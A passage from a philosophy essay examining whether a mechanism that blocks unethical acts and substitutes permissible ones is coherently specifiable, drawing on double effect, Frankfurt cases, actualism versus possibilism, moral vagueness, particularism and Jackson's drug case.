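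Savulescu and Maslen respond to worries of this kind by saying that common morality requires "some objective standards", so not just any values will do. That is sensible, but each objective standard they add makes the system less like autocorrect and more like an override mechanism.

So autocorrect is a poor model for the override mechanism. The mechanism can still be coherent, since it can take its standard from a moral theory instead of from the agent. But the agent's intention then no longer determines what should replace a blocked act.

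### Choosing among permissible fallbacks

Suppose a woman asks a friend whether he told her employer that she was looking for another job. He did, and he is about to say, "It wasn't me." Assume that this lie would be wrong, but that it would be permissible to tell the truth, stay silent or change the subject. An override mechanism has to prevent the lie, but which of the other three should replace it?

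One rule is to choose the permissible act nearest to the one he attempted, but which act is nearest depends on how the designer measures distance. If the measure is wording, the nearest thing to "It wasn't me" may well be "It was me", which is a full confession. Changing the subject is nearer if the measure is the effect on the woman, because she still doesn't learn the truth.

Spelling correctors face a version of this problem, since all six candidates for "acress" are one edit away. They choose among them by combining closeness with how likely each word is. Jurafsky and Martin explain that designers can adjust the balance by raising the word's probability, P(w), to a power λ, which they tune on a set of errors whose intended words are known. A designer of fallbacks could combine several measures of distance in the same way, but would have no such set to tune them on, because a liar wasn't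 trying to perform some permissible act instead.

The nearest-act rule has two further defects. It tends to pick acts that are only just permissible. If it is acceptable to mislead people with true statements, the rule might have him say "I've never even met your boss", which is true because he sent an email. And sometimes there is no nearest act. If a driver may go at any speed below 50 but not at 50, for every permissible speed there is another closer to 50. A designer can fix this by rounding to the nearest whole number, which is harmless but is another choice that the moral theory does not determine.

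Another rule lets the agent's preferences decide. The mechanism removes the wrong options from his ranking and returns the highest one left. He would presumably rather change the subject than say nothing, and rather say nothing than confess, so he asks about her holiday. This recovers some of what made autocorrect attractive, because the fallback now depends on what he prefers. At least by his own ranking, the fallback also interferes with him less than the other permissible options would.

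The rule requires much more information than the nearest-act rule. The mechanism must have his ranking of options he may never have considered, and he may have no definite ranking of them. He may also favor changing the subject only because it is the next best way to keep the truth from the woman. If that motive makes changing the subject wrong, the mechanism should have ruled that option out along with the lie. The rule also gives him no reason to stop trying to lie, so if she repeats her question, the mechanism may have to make him change the subject again.

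Stopping him looks like the most modest choice because it requires no ranking and no measure of distance. Here it means he stays silent, which we have assumed is permissible. But silence can also be an answer. If the woman had said, "Tell me now if it was you, otherwise I'll assume it wasn't", stopping him would deceive her about as effectively as the lie. The timing matters too. If he had begun to say "I didn't tell them" and the mechanism cut him off after the first syllable of "didn't", she would hear "I did".

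Spelling correctors can also flag an error and leave the correction to the writer. Zesch and colleagues designed their program to do this for language learners. An override mechanism could likewise hold back the lie and let the man choose again until he chose something permissible. The mechanism would then not have to guess his preferences. This would suit conversations better than car crashes, because the agent needs time to choose and the pause itself has to be permissible. A stubborn liar might never choose anything else, in which case the mechanism would become a stopping version.

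None of these rules is correct in the way that "actress" was. When Zesch and colleagues' program cannot distinguish "county" from "country", the writer still knows which word was meant. But a designer who cannot decide between silence and a confession may have nothing further to find out, because the man meant neither and the moral theory permits both.

This does not make the override mechanism incoherent, because several devices meet the specification. Each prevents the lie, replaces it with something permissible and does nothing when the man tells the truth of his own accord. A designer can fully specify a device by picking one of these rules, adding another to break ties and tossing a coin if any ties remain.

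The choice can matter a lot to the people involved. A mechanism that makes the man confess may end the friendship, and one that makes him ask about her holiday may leave her trusting someone she shouldn't. A designer could not defend choosing confession by saying the mechanism only enforces morality, because by assumption morality did not require him to confess.

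## What does the mechanism judge: a movement, an intention or a plan?

A designer has to decide what goes into the mechanism as well as what fallback comes out. The function M takes a situation s and an attempted act a, and so far a has been fairly obvious, such as stealing a wallet or telling a lie. But the man who lies about having spoken to his friend's employer is also moving his lips, speaking English and trying to keep a friend, and only the description "lying" shows what is wrong with what he is doing.

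### One movement, several acts

*Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, reproduces the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's imagined case of a man pumping drinking water into a house. He knows that someone has poisoned the source. The people inside are party chiefs, who are carrying out an extermination, and their families. As his arm goes up and down, the man is contracting muscles, pumping water and poisoning the household. He is also clicking out a rhythm with the pump and casting a face-like shadow on a rockery.

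Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* contrasts this with Alvin Goldman's view that flipping the switch and turning on the light are two distinct acts.

Goldman counts the pumping and the poisoning as different acts, which causes trouble if a designer applies the two conditions to each act separately. Suppose the poisoning is wrong, if only because the families live there too, but pumping water as such is not. Under the non-interference condition, the mechanism must then allow the pumping, and under the blocking condition it must prevent the poisoning. No device can do both without purifying the water.

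The obvious remedy is to let *a* stand for everything the man would be doing and ask whether all of it together is permissible. The mechanism then blocks the clicking along with the poisoning. This doesn't break the rule that ethical actions be left untouched, because the clicking was part of a wrong act. Blocking every act that looks wrong under some description would be a mistake, since someone who breaks a promise to save a life may be acting well.

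The case of the traveller with the lookalike suitcase raised the question of whose knowledge limits the description. The answer matters more in the pump case. If *a* includes only what the agent knows, the mechanism will allow a man who knows nothing about the poison to pump, and the household will die.

### The two bombers

*Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) compares two hypothetical pilots in a just war who each bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. They make the same movements, destroy the same two buildings and help to win the same war. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees the children's deaths without intending them. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrender, and aims at the facility only because bombing it will produce an explosion big enough to kill them.

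The doctrine of double effect sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect when causing the same harm as a means to the same end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* adds that the good achieved must be proportionate to the harm, so the tactical bomber could not destroy a hospital to hit a single lorry. If the military target is important enough, the tactical bomber may drop his bombs, but the terror bomber still may not.

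A device that takes only movements and their surroundings as input cannot enforce this doctrine. Both pilots are in the same situation s and make the same movement m to release the bombs, so M(s,m) must be the same for both. If the device lets m through, the terror bomber succeeds and the blocking condition fails. If it returns anything else, it stops the tactical bomber from doing something permissible. Predicting the consequences more accurately would not help, because they are the same in both cases.

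The problem goes away if the input is a movement together with an intention, because P(s) can then contain the tactical bombing and exclude the terror bombing. But if the mechanism replaces unethical actions, the smallest correction would be to give the terror bomber the tactical bomber's intention and leave his movement unchanged. The mechanism would then meet its specification even though the bombs would still fall and kill the children.

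Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon deny that the pilots' intentions make this difference. Thomson imagines a pilot asking in advance whether he may drop the bombs. A believer in double effect would have to tell him that it depends on what he would intend, and she finds it absurd that he should settle the matter by examining his own mind. She thinks the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world.

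In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon distinguishes between using moral principles to decide what to do and using them afterwards to criticise how somebody decided. On his view, the terror bomber reasons badly because he treats demoralising the public as a justification for killing civilians. His raid is still permissible, whatever he intends, if destroying the target would justify it. Scanlon returned to the subject in *Moral Dimensions* (2008).

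If Thomson and Scanlon are right, a device could judge the raid by watching only the aeroplane and the buildings, and one that stopped the terror bomber for his motives would breach the non-interference condition. But the device would still need to know people's intentions in other cases. Suppose you tell a close friend your strategy for winning an election, and she listens without mentioning that she means to run for the same post. Scanlon thinks she wrongs you because you are confiding in her on a false basis, not because of her intention as such. But a device could not detect the wrong without knowing what she intends, since a friend who had no plan to run could listen in the same way.

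McMahan defends the relevance of intention. He says that people who want to know whether an act is permissible have usually not yet formed an intention, so nobody is telling them to examine their own minds for one. The terror bomber does have an intention and can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason. McMahan answers that he may not. The disagreement over whether intention matters rests partly on intuitions about cases. Moschella reports that Steinhoff, a critic of double effect, sees no moral difference between cases that differ only in intention.

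Even with a mind-reading device, it can be hard to say whether a harm is a side effect of what someone does or so close to their means that they must intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a doctor who removes the cancerous womb of a pregnant woman and one who performs an abortion to save the mother's life. Catholic tradition treats the death of the fetus as a side effect in the first case and a means in the second, but one can describe it either way in both. Reading the doctors' thoughts might not settle which description is right. The designer also couldn't safely rely on how people ordinarily talk about intentions, because Joshua Knobe's experiments indicate that we are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when we disapprove of it. A device that used those judgements would take as input the kind of moral verdicts it was meant to produce.

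Another of Thomson's examples causes trouble for the fallback. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner, so he buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obvious that Alfred may give it to her. McMahan thinks Alfred may not give it to her in order to kill her, but may do so with an acceptable intention, and might even have a duty to if the cure is cheap and has no better use.

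Suppose he does have this duty, and a mechanism enforces McMahan's verdicts. It cannot simply stop Alfred, because withholding the cure is wrong too. The only permissible act is to give her the medicine for a decent reason, which he cannot have while he believes it is poison. The mechanism would therefore have to correct his belief as well as his intention. McMahan adds that what is permissible can differ depending on whether it is judged by the agent's beliefs, his evidence or the facts. If a loving husband reasonably mistook the cure for poison, withholding it would be permissible given his beliefs and evidence, but not given the facts. The designer has to choose which kind of permissibility to enforce.

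McMahan would encourage Alfred to go ahead, because he thinks we have little reason to prevent acts that are wrong only in their intention. His view is a reason not to build a mechanism that blocks such acts, but it doesn't make the mechanism incoherent.

### Before or after the decision

A device that reads intentions has to read them at a particular moment. The God Machine of the 2012 story intervenes only after someone has decided to kill. This is soon enough to save the victim, but if deciding to kill is itself a wrong act, the machine has failed to block it. The freaky mechanism intervenes before the decision, so it needs an earlier sign of what the person is going to decide.

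Robert Kane and David Widerker have each argued that no sign can do this if free choices are undetermined, as libertarians about free will believe. They were answering Harry Frankfurt's argument about responsibility, from which the freaky mechanism comes. Frankfurt's original has a controller in place of the mechanism. *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* (Cain 2014) sets out both versions of the objection. In Kane's, nothing settles what Jones will choose until he chooses it, so the controller cannot know beforehand. If the controller waits to find out, it is too late to intervene, and if he acts first, the choice is the controller's doing and not Jones's.

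In Widerker's example, the controller relies on a sign. Jones blushes and, a moment later, decides to kill Smith, as the controller wanted. The controller would have intervened only if Jones had not blushed. If the blush shows that there are already causes sufficient for the decision, the decision is determined, and a libertarian will deny that Jones is responsible for it. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided to spare Smith.

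An override mechanism has to detect the opposite kind of decision, but its design involves the same choice. Suppose men tend to flush before they decide to hit someone. If every man who flushes goes on to make that decision, and nobody else does, the mechanism can act on the flush and satisfy both conditions. If the decision is still open after the flush, some of the men who flush would have decided against hitting anyone, and the mechanism interferes with them needlessly. If some men make the decision without flushing, it misses them. It could still be right every time by luck, but no design could guarantee this.

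Anyone who thinks that causes settle our choices in advance can accept the first half of Widerker's dilemma. John Fischer has defended Frankfurt's side starting from that half, and Widerker and Goetz argue in *Fischer against the dilemma defence* that he fails. An override mechanism doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires Jones to be predictable, not responsible.

The main reply from those who keep the choice undetermined is that the device should detect something the person needs in order to make the decision, rather than something that guarantees it. Cain cites Derk Pereboom's tax evasion example. If nobody can decide to hit someone without flushing first, a device that acts on every flush will prevent every such decision. Men who do not flush decide for themselves, though none of them will decide to hit anyone.

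In *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, Lockie (2014) finds that Pereboom's cases do not adequately defend Frankfurt. For an override mechanism, the more basic drawback is that it interferes with every man who flushes but would have calmed down. Frankfurt's argument can ignore those men because it needs only one person whom the controller leaves alone, but the non-interference condition protects all of them.

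Cain's own reply to Kane has the same drawback. He imagines an atom that moves at random but never jumps, and a controller who wants it to be at point P at noon. The controller lets it wander, but steps in if it is ever more than a tenth of a metre from P with less than a tenth of a second to go, or more than a hundredth of a metre away with less than a hundredth of a second to go, and so on. An atom that stays within these shrinking limits must arrive at P, so the controller can guarantee the result even though nothing determines it beforehand. But he would also move an atom that strayed outside the limits, even though it might have come back by itself.

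Alfred Mele and David Robb describe a device that needs no prior sign of what a person will decide. It runs in the background and takes effect at the moment of decision, if and only if the person does not independently make the decision it is designed to produce. Such a device would block unethical decisions and leave ethical ones untouched even if choices are undetermined, but it is harder to explain how it could work than what it does.

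A designer can avoid most of this by leaving decisions alone. Kane's controller is too late because he wants to control the choice itself. A mechanism that blocks only outward acts can intervene after a man decides to throw a punch and before it lands. It has no such interval for wrongs that take place entirely in the mind, like the silent diatribe against God in David Lewis's example.

### Should Professor Procrastinate say yes?

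Some wrongs take several steps, and it is not always clear which step the mechanism should judge. The standard example comes from Holly Smith, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in an influential paper of 1986. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these outcomes:

| What Procrastinate does | What happens to the student |
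|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | Gets a first-rate job offer |
| Declines | Gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer |
| Accepts and never writes it | Gets no offer |

Procrastinate is able to accept and write the review. But if she accepted, she would freely fail to write it.

Possibilists hold that an agent ought to take a step if it belongs to the best course of action she could follow over the rest of her life. Procrastinate ought to accept, since accepting is part of accepting and writing. Actualists compare what would in fact happen if she took each step. She ought to decline, since a second-rate offer is better than none. So a possibilist mechanism would stop her from saying no and an actualist mechanism would stop her from saying yes, although the two sides agree about what she can do and what she would do. (Assume here that what she would do means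 what she would do without the mechanism.)

The usual objection to possibilism is that Procrastinate will bring about the worst outcome if she accepts, as possibilism says she ought to. A replacing version of the mechanism could prevent this by also making her write the review when the time came. A stopping version could keep her from declining, but it could not make her write the review.

Critics also point out that a friend who knew her habits would advise her to decline. Possibilists can agree, replying that the friend ought to do the best the friend can, which may mean advising her against what she ought to do. An override mechanism can't work around her failings in this way, because its job is to enforce her obligations.

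Actualism has a different difficulty because it gives Procrastinate two obligations she cannot both meet. She ought to accept and write the review, because that is better than declining, but she also ought to decline. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, Jackson and Pargetter admit that this looks like a refutation, but argue that she can still do everything she ought. On their account, she ought to decline only because she would not write the review if she accepted. If she did accept and write it, she would have had no obligation to decline.

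This may satisfy Procrastinate, but the mechanism must either block her or let her continue when she starts typing "Yes". Suppose she sincerely intends to write the review, as procrastinators often do. If a is "accept", it is wrong and the mechanism must block it. If a is "accept and then write the review", it is required and the mechanism must let it through. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter as saying that the right set of options depends on which question you want answered. A designer who follows them therefore has to pick the question, by deciding how long a stretch of behaviour counts as one attempt.

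In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe a test that would resolve this. A course of action is securable only if the agent can now form an intention that would lead her to carry it out. If no resolution Procrastinate could make today would lead her to write the review, then accepting and writing is not securable, and she has no obligation to do it. On that view, the mechanism can make her decline. But the view faces an objection that critics have long raised against actualism, that she escapes a duty because she is bad at keeping her resolutions.

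### Hooker's action plans

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, judges what he calls action plans, which include the agent's reasons and the conditions under which she means to act. For example, someone running for a bus plans to cross the street if she wants to catch a bus, the stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. If she has not noticed a car, you can pull her out of its way without violating her autonomy, because she never planned to cross in front of one. The two bombers have different plans because they act for different reasons.

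Hooker's interference principle allows coercion to prevent unethical behaviour, provided it prevents "nothing more than the unethical behavior". This comes close to combining the override mechanism's two conditions. Under this principle, you may grab a mugger's arm, but you may not tie up and gag a man to stop him falsifying his tax form, because that would also prevent many things he is entitled to do. You could instead tip off the government or hide the form. Hooker notes that hiding it might be wrong because it is deceptive, but it would not violate the man's autonomy.

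He also imagines a household robot that can give reasons for what it does. If all it does is destroy the furniture whenever its owner is away, the owner may lock it in a closet. But if it wrecks the living room between mopping the kitchen and cleaning the toilet, locking it up would also stop the housework. Hooker suggests installing a fix, a small override mechanism, that aborts the robot's sequence of actions whenever it starts on the furniture. To be minimal in his sense, the mechanism must abort only the wrecking and let the robot go on to clean the toilet.

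Hooker calls the general problem "overkill". His main example is prison, which prevents further crimes but also many ethical acts. He thinks minimal interference is hard to achieve with people. Even holding a mugger's arm to stop the mugging also stops him from using that arm to look at his watch. A mechanism that acted on decisions could interfere less, because it could change the decision to mug someone and leave the arm free.

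When overkill is unavoidable, Hooker appeals to implied consent. You may tie up a burglar who is wrecking your house if you must rationally suppose that he would restrain you to the same degree for wrecking his. In that case, he has already adopted your plan, with the roles reversed. The plan must also be coherent, and tying him up must not be wrong for some other reason.

Implied consent might justify the rope, but it doesn't help the override mechanism meet its specification. The rope also blocks ethical actions the burglar may have been planning, such as telephoning his mother, and the non-interference condition has no exception for people who would have done the same to you. The principle also gives the most protection to the mildest burglars, because a burglar who would never tie anybody up has not consented to being tied up. On Hooker's account, tying him up therefore violates his autonomy.

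The interference principle rests on the surprising claim that unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency. Hooker starts from the idea that a reason that justifies an act for one person must justify it for everyone in the same position. Suppose someone lies simply because it is convenient. If everyone did that, nobody would believe the lies and lying would be pointless, so the liar's policy defeats its own purpose. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasons are too incoherent to explain the lie, which makes it mere behaviour, like a hiccup, and that only ethical behaviour counts as action.

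Even if the argument shows that the liar cannot justify his lie, his reasons still explain it. He wanted to deceive someone, and he expected her to believe him because most people usually tell the truth. His reasons make sense of the lie because he did not expect everyone else to act on them. Davidson explains an action by citing something the agent wanted and a belief that the action would serve it, and his examples include a jealous poisoner and a man who cheats his son out of greed. Hooker also says that we need to know people's reasons to tell whether their behaviour is ethical, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that wrongdoers do not act for reasons.

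If Hooker were right, there would be no unethical actions, and the override mechanism could satisfy the blocking condition by doing nothing. It would therefore need a new description. If it were described as blocking behaviour that isn't action, it would have to block hiccups too. To block muggings but not hiccups, it would need to pick out behaviour that goes wrong through bad reasons, but Hooker says those reasons cannot explain the behaviour.

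A designer can reject this claim and still require minimal interference. Even if the mugger fully understands his reasons for acting, it would still be possible to prevent only the mugging.

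## Is every act either ethical or unethical?

A mugging is an easy case because almost everyone agrees that it is wrong. The override mechanism also has to classify everything else that people attempt, and the definition of the function M requires that each of those acts either is or isn't in P(s), the set of permissible acts in the situation. But people call acts shabby, or a little unfair, or wrong in a way, and often they aren't sure what to call them.

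### Degrees of wrongness

Whether the mechanism blocks an act depends on whether the act is wrong, not on how wrong it is. Suppose a man sells the house he inherited from his aunt without telling his cousins, who spent every summer there and would have liked to see it once more. Many people would think less of him but accept that he had a right to sell. If they are correct, his act is bad but permissible, and the mechanism must allow it. By contrast, if taking a colleague's last biscuit is even slightly wrong, the mechanism must block it.

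These results don't contradict each other, though they may seem out of proportion. Similarly, a pass mark divides exam scripts into two groups even though some passes are poor and some failures are close.

The scale is more of a problem if morality has no threshold separating ethical acts from unethical ones. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, mentions the possibility of an entirely scalar theory, which ranks acts as better or worse but has no terms such as "permissible" or "required". Suppose a woman has £100 to spare. A scalar theory might rank giving all of it to a malaria charity above giving £60, and giving £60 above giving £10. But it doesn't classify giving £10 as wrong or not wrong, so M has no P(s) to work with.

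A designer can add a pass mark for permissible acts. If an act has to do at least 50 units of good, P(s) will be empty whenever nothing the woman can do is that good. If an act only has to come within 50 units of the best one available, P(s) will always have a member, provided there is a best one. The second rule gives a well-defined mechanism, but the theory does not determine whether the margin should be 50 units or 5, so the designer has to choose.

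Even theories that set a threshold for acting ethically may set two. Some utilitarians say that the woman has most reason to give the whole £100, but that she could give much less and still be a minimally decent person. A mechanism that enforced the first standard would make her give it all, while one that enforced the second would usually not intervene. Degrees of wrongness therefore don't make the mechanism incoherent, and at most they require the designer to supply a threshold.

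### One more day

The threshold may not have an exact location. Suppose a man borrows £200 from a friend and promises to pay her back soon. By the end of the week he has the money. He does nothing wrong if he waits one more day, and he does do something wrong if he waits ten years, but it is hard to believe that any single day makes the difference. That suggests the following argument:

1. Waiting one day is permissible.
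2. If waiting n days is permissible, so is waiting n + 1 days.
3. Therefore, waiting 3,650 days is permissible.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap, because a famous version is about how many grains of sand make a heap. Schoenfield gives other moral examples. A father may look away from his two-year-old in a park for one second but not for five minutes. It is wrong to amputate someone's arm to save one other person's life, but permissible to do it to save a billion people.

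The question is unavoidable because each morning, when the man decides to put off paying until tomorrow, the mechanism has to either let him or make him pay.

According to epistemicism, there is a last permissible day, but we cannot know which it is. Hawthorne (2022) defends this view in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* and shows that the argument for a sharp line needs few assumptions. His argument concerns the father in the park, but it also applies to the loan. If waiting one day is permissible and waiting 3,650 days is not, the second premise must be false for at least one value of n, which means that waiting n days is permissible and waiting n + 1 days is not. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting one of those two obvious judgements or a standard rule of logic.

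Epistemicists also need to explain why nobody can find the line. Hawthorne follows the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who thinks that the exact meaning of a vague word depends on countless small facts about how people use it. If English speakers had used "permissible" slightly differently, the word would have referred to a slightly different property. Someone who guessed the right day would therefore only be lucky. Hawthorne allows that a being with far greater powers than ours could know the answer.

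If epistemicism is true, P(s) is well defined and vagueness doesn't prevent M from existing. God could operate the mechanism, but human designers could get the day right only by luck, and they would never know that they had. It would also seem strange for the mechanism to do nothing on day 97 and make the man transfer the money on day 98, when the two days hardly differ morally. Dougherty suggests in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* that if such tiny changes can make an act wrong, we may have to attach less importance to the difference between permissible and wrong acts.

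Other philosophers think that nothing settles where the line is. On one version of this view, this is because we never decided exactly how to use the word "permissible". Schoenfield argues that people who believe in robust moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks or says, cannot accept this. She imagines a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible, who then find their answer by analysing survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". Schoenfield finds it implausible that facts about word use could settle such a question. She directs the same argument at Williamson's view, and concludes that if there are robust moral facts and morality is vague, the vagueness is in morality itself and would remain even for an omniscient being with a perfect language.

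Hawthorne replies that the argument misunderstands epistemicism. Williamson thinks that meaning depends on use but that there is no procedure for calculating meaning from use, so the couple's night of analysis would not help them. *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness* defends the linguistic explanation instead, and argues that it is compatible with at least one kind of moral realism.

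If nothing settles where the line is, supervaluationism, a popular theory of vagueness, implies that a suitable mechanism exists but that no particular device is definitely suitable. According to this theory, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. Suppose that any day from the 30th to the 200th would be an acceptable place to draw it. For each number k in that range, let D(k) be a device that allows the man to wait k days and no longer. "One of these devices meets both conditions" is then true, because wherever we draw the line, one device matches it. But "D(90) meets both conditions" is not true, since it is false if we draw the line at day 91, and every other device in the range has the same problem.

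Some theories of vagueness abandon standard logic, but this may not get rid of unknowable boundaries. MacFarlane (2019) wants to avoid such boundaries, but admits in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that many of epistemicism's nonclassical rivals are also committed to them.

Vagueness therefore leaves some cases undecided or, if epistemicists are right, decided in a way we cannot discover. A designer could avoid this by writing "thirty days" into the specification. That might be a sensible rule about loans, and the law has many like it, but the mechanism would then enforce the designer's deadline rather than one that follows from morality.

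### Can there be verdicts without principles?

Another difficulty, according to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, is that the same feature can count for an act in one situation and not in another. Suppose you borrow a book from a friend and then discover that she stole it from a library. Having borrowed something from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but Dancy thinks that in this case it is no reason at all. If any feature can stop counting in this way, no finite list of features will settle every case.

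In its boldest form, particularism holds that there are no defensible moral principles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. A more cautious form allows that there may be some but denies that moral thought depends on them. W. D. Ross, whose view was more moderate, thought that some considerations, such as having made a promise, always count in favour of an act. But he saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do overall, according to the encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*.

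Defenders of principles can reply to the example of the book by building the exception into the principle. The revised principle might be that you should return what you borrow to whoever has a right to it. A particularist will look for a further exception, such as an owner who wants his axe back to attack his neighbour. Defenders can add another clause, or argue that some features of an act always count for it or always count against it. For example, it is hard to think of a case where making an animal suffer does not count against an act at all. Richard Holton has suggested a compromise in which there are moral principles but no finite number of them covers everything.

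The override mechanism can be coherent whichever side of this argument is right. M needs a verdict in each situation, and particularists can supply one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains, they think that an act's relevant features in its context determine its moral status. M can therefore exist even if nobody could write a rule that generates all the verdicts. But the description of the situation must include whatever might matter, such as how your friend got the book.

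Particularism makes more difference to how someone might build the device. A designer who cannot write a complete rulebook would need something more like a good judge, who can recognise what matters in a new case. Dancy's 2004 definition of particularism, on which moral thought and judgement are possible without a suitable supply of principles, gives this approach some support. The review of *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this is obviously true if taken literally. If so, a device that judges without principles should be theoretically possible too.

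### Jackson's three drugs

If the situation includes everything relevant, it might include facts that the agent cannot know. Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case shows why this matters. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) quotes it in full. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

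Michael Zimmerman put numbers on a version of the case, which Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, sets out. A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −100. If Jill thinks B is equally likely to cure or kill, its expected value is

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25.

The same goes for C. Suppose that A is certain to bring partial relief, and that B is in fact the cure.

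| Option | Expected value on Jill's evidence | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 40 |
| Drug B | −25 | 50 |
| Drug C | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 |

Assume for simplicity that only the best option is permissible. P(s) then contains only B if the facts decide which option is best, and only A if Jill's evidence does. A mechanism based on the facts would therefore block A and leave her only B, while one based on her evidence would block B and leave her only A. Most people think that Jill should give A, even though she knows that either B or C is better.

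Zimmerman thinks this shows that the facts don't determine which act is right. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong, and a conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give A, so A cannot be wrong merely because another drug would have been better. But Fred Feldman, discussing a similar case, insists that the right act is the one that is actually best. Mason, like Zimmerman, prefers the evidence-relative view, but points out that we use "right" in several ways. If Jill later learns that John's blood type determined which drug would cure him, she can say that B would have been the right choice, and John can still say that she was right to play safe.

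Either sense gives a coherent mechanism, but no mechanism can enforce both, because no drug is permissible in both senses.

A designer who picks the evidence-relative sense must also choose whose evidence counts. Jackson uses the agent's actual beliefs. Mason objects that these could be crazy and prefers the beliefs that a reasonable person would have in the agent's position. The designer could also use the mechanism's own evidence, but if the mechanism knows which drug kills, this gives the same verdict as going by the facts.

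Sometimes an agent has too little evidence to know how likely each outcome is. Smith describes a doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. If he does nothing, she might lose the use of her right foot. He could instead prescribe one of two treatments, but she might lose the use of her left hand with one and her right hand with the other. Harry doesn't know how likely any of these outcomes is, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, because its worst outcome is less bad than that of either treatment. By Zimmerman's reasoning, expected value would then not be the test of wrongness either, and Smith takes this as a sign that Zimmerman's reasoning is faulty.

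A mechanism that enforced expected value would make Harry prescribe one of the treatments instead of letting him be cautious, even though his evidence favours neither. This gives a designer a reason to consider another standard when the probabilities are unknown, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

### What if people disagree about morality?

So far the designer has had a moral theory to start from, but people disagree about which theory is correct. Schaefer argues that, because of this disagreement, we cannot be confident that directly changing people's conduct improves it. That is a good reason to hesitate before switching a mechanism on, but it does not show that the mechanism is badly defined, since people can disagree about a question that has an answer.

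Whether this question has an answer depends on what moral claims are. A robust realist thinks there are moral facts that hold independently of anyone's opinion. Vagueness aside, on this view those facts determine P(s) in every situation, so a designer who starts from the wrong moral theory builds the wrong device, even if nobody notices the mistake.

A relativist thinks acts are right or wrong only relative to a standard, such as a society's moral code, so an instruction to block wrong acts is incomplete, like an instruction to drive on the correct side of the road. The designer can complete it by naming a code, but sometimes there is a case for more than one. Suppose a carpet seller comes from a society that tolerates lies while haggling, and his customer comes from one that condemns them. If he is about to lie about the carpet's age, the instruction has to specify whether to apply his code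 or hers. The mechanism cannot always satisfy every code, because one may require what another forbids.

Expressivists think that moral judgements are attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not represent facts. An expressivist who calls an act wrong is not reporting that she disapproves of it, so "block whatever is wrong" does not mean "block whatever I disapprove of". She can still use her moral views to specify which acts the device should block. Someone with different moral views could agree with her about what the device does but deny that it blocks all and only wrong acts. She would regard this disagreement as a clash of attitudes.

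Borderline cases are harder for expressivists. Dougherty asks what attitude someone has when she judges that an act is neither definitely wrong nor definitely permissible. She might be unsure or ambivalent, or there might be no definite answer about which attitude she has. If the designer is ambivalent about a loan that is 90 days overdue, her attitudes alone will not determine what the mechanism should do.

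An error theorist thinks that all moral judgements are false because there are no moral facts. In that case, no act is wrong, so every act is permissible. The specification is coherent, but a device that does nothing would satisfy it.

### Sticking to clear and grave wrongs

The obvious reply to all these difficulties is to build a less ambitious device. The God Machine prevents murder but not petty theft, so it doesn't need a rule for when a man has waited too long to repay £200.

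However, some cases remain difficult even when the stakes are serious. Schoenfield's amputation series involves a serious injury, and the number of lives that would justify it is as vague as the number of days the man may wait. In Jackson's case, the patient might die. A machine that forbids killing patients still has to decide whether to allow a doctor to gamble on drug B when the drug will in fact cure John.

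It helps more to restrict the machine to wrongs that are clear as well as grave. The machine would then leave borderline cases alone, but "clear" has borderline cases too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of vagueness gives the example of twilight, which is a borderline period between day and night but has no sharp boundary with day. Similarly, some overdue loans are neither clearly borderline nor clearly wrong. Restricting the machine to clear wrongs doesn't make the line sharp, but it moves the line to a place where mistakes matter less, because an act near the edge of clear wrongness is at least very doubtful.

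The bioethicist David DeGrazia has suggested another way to find the clear cases. In discussing which kinds of moral enhancement a state might support when its citizens disagree about morality, he proposes keeping to improvements that people with any reasonable moral outlook would welcome. He counts socialism, libertarianism and moral conservatism as reasonable, along with the main ethical theories that treat people as equals, but not neo-Nazism or apartheid. He thinks the reasonable outlooks have a good deal in common, including the view that sadism, impulsive violence and serious prejudice against outsiders are moral defects. He admits that it is very hard to define "reasonable" without begging the question.

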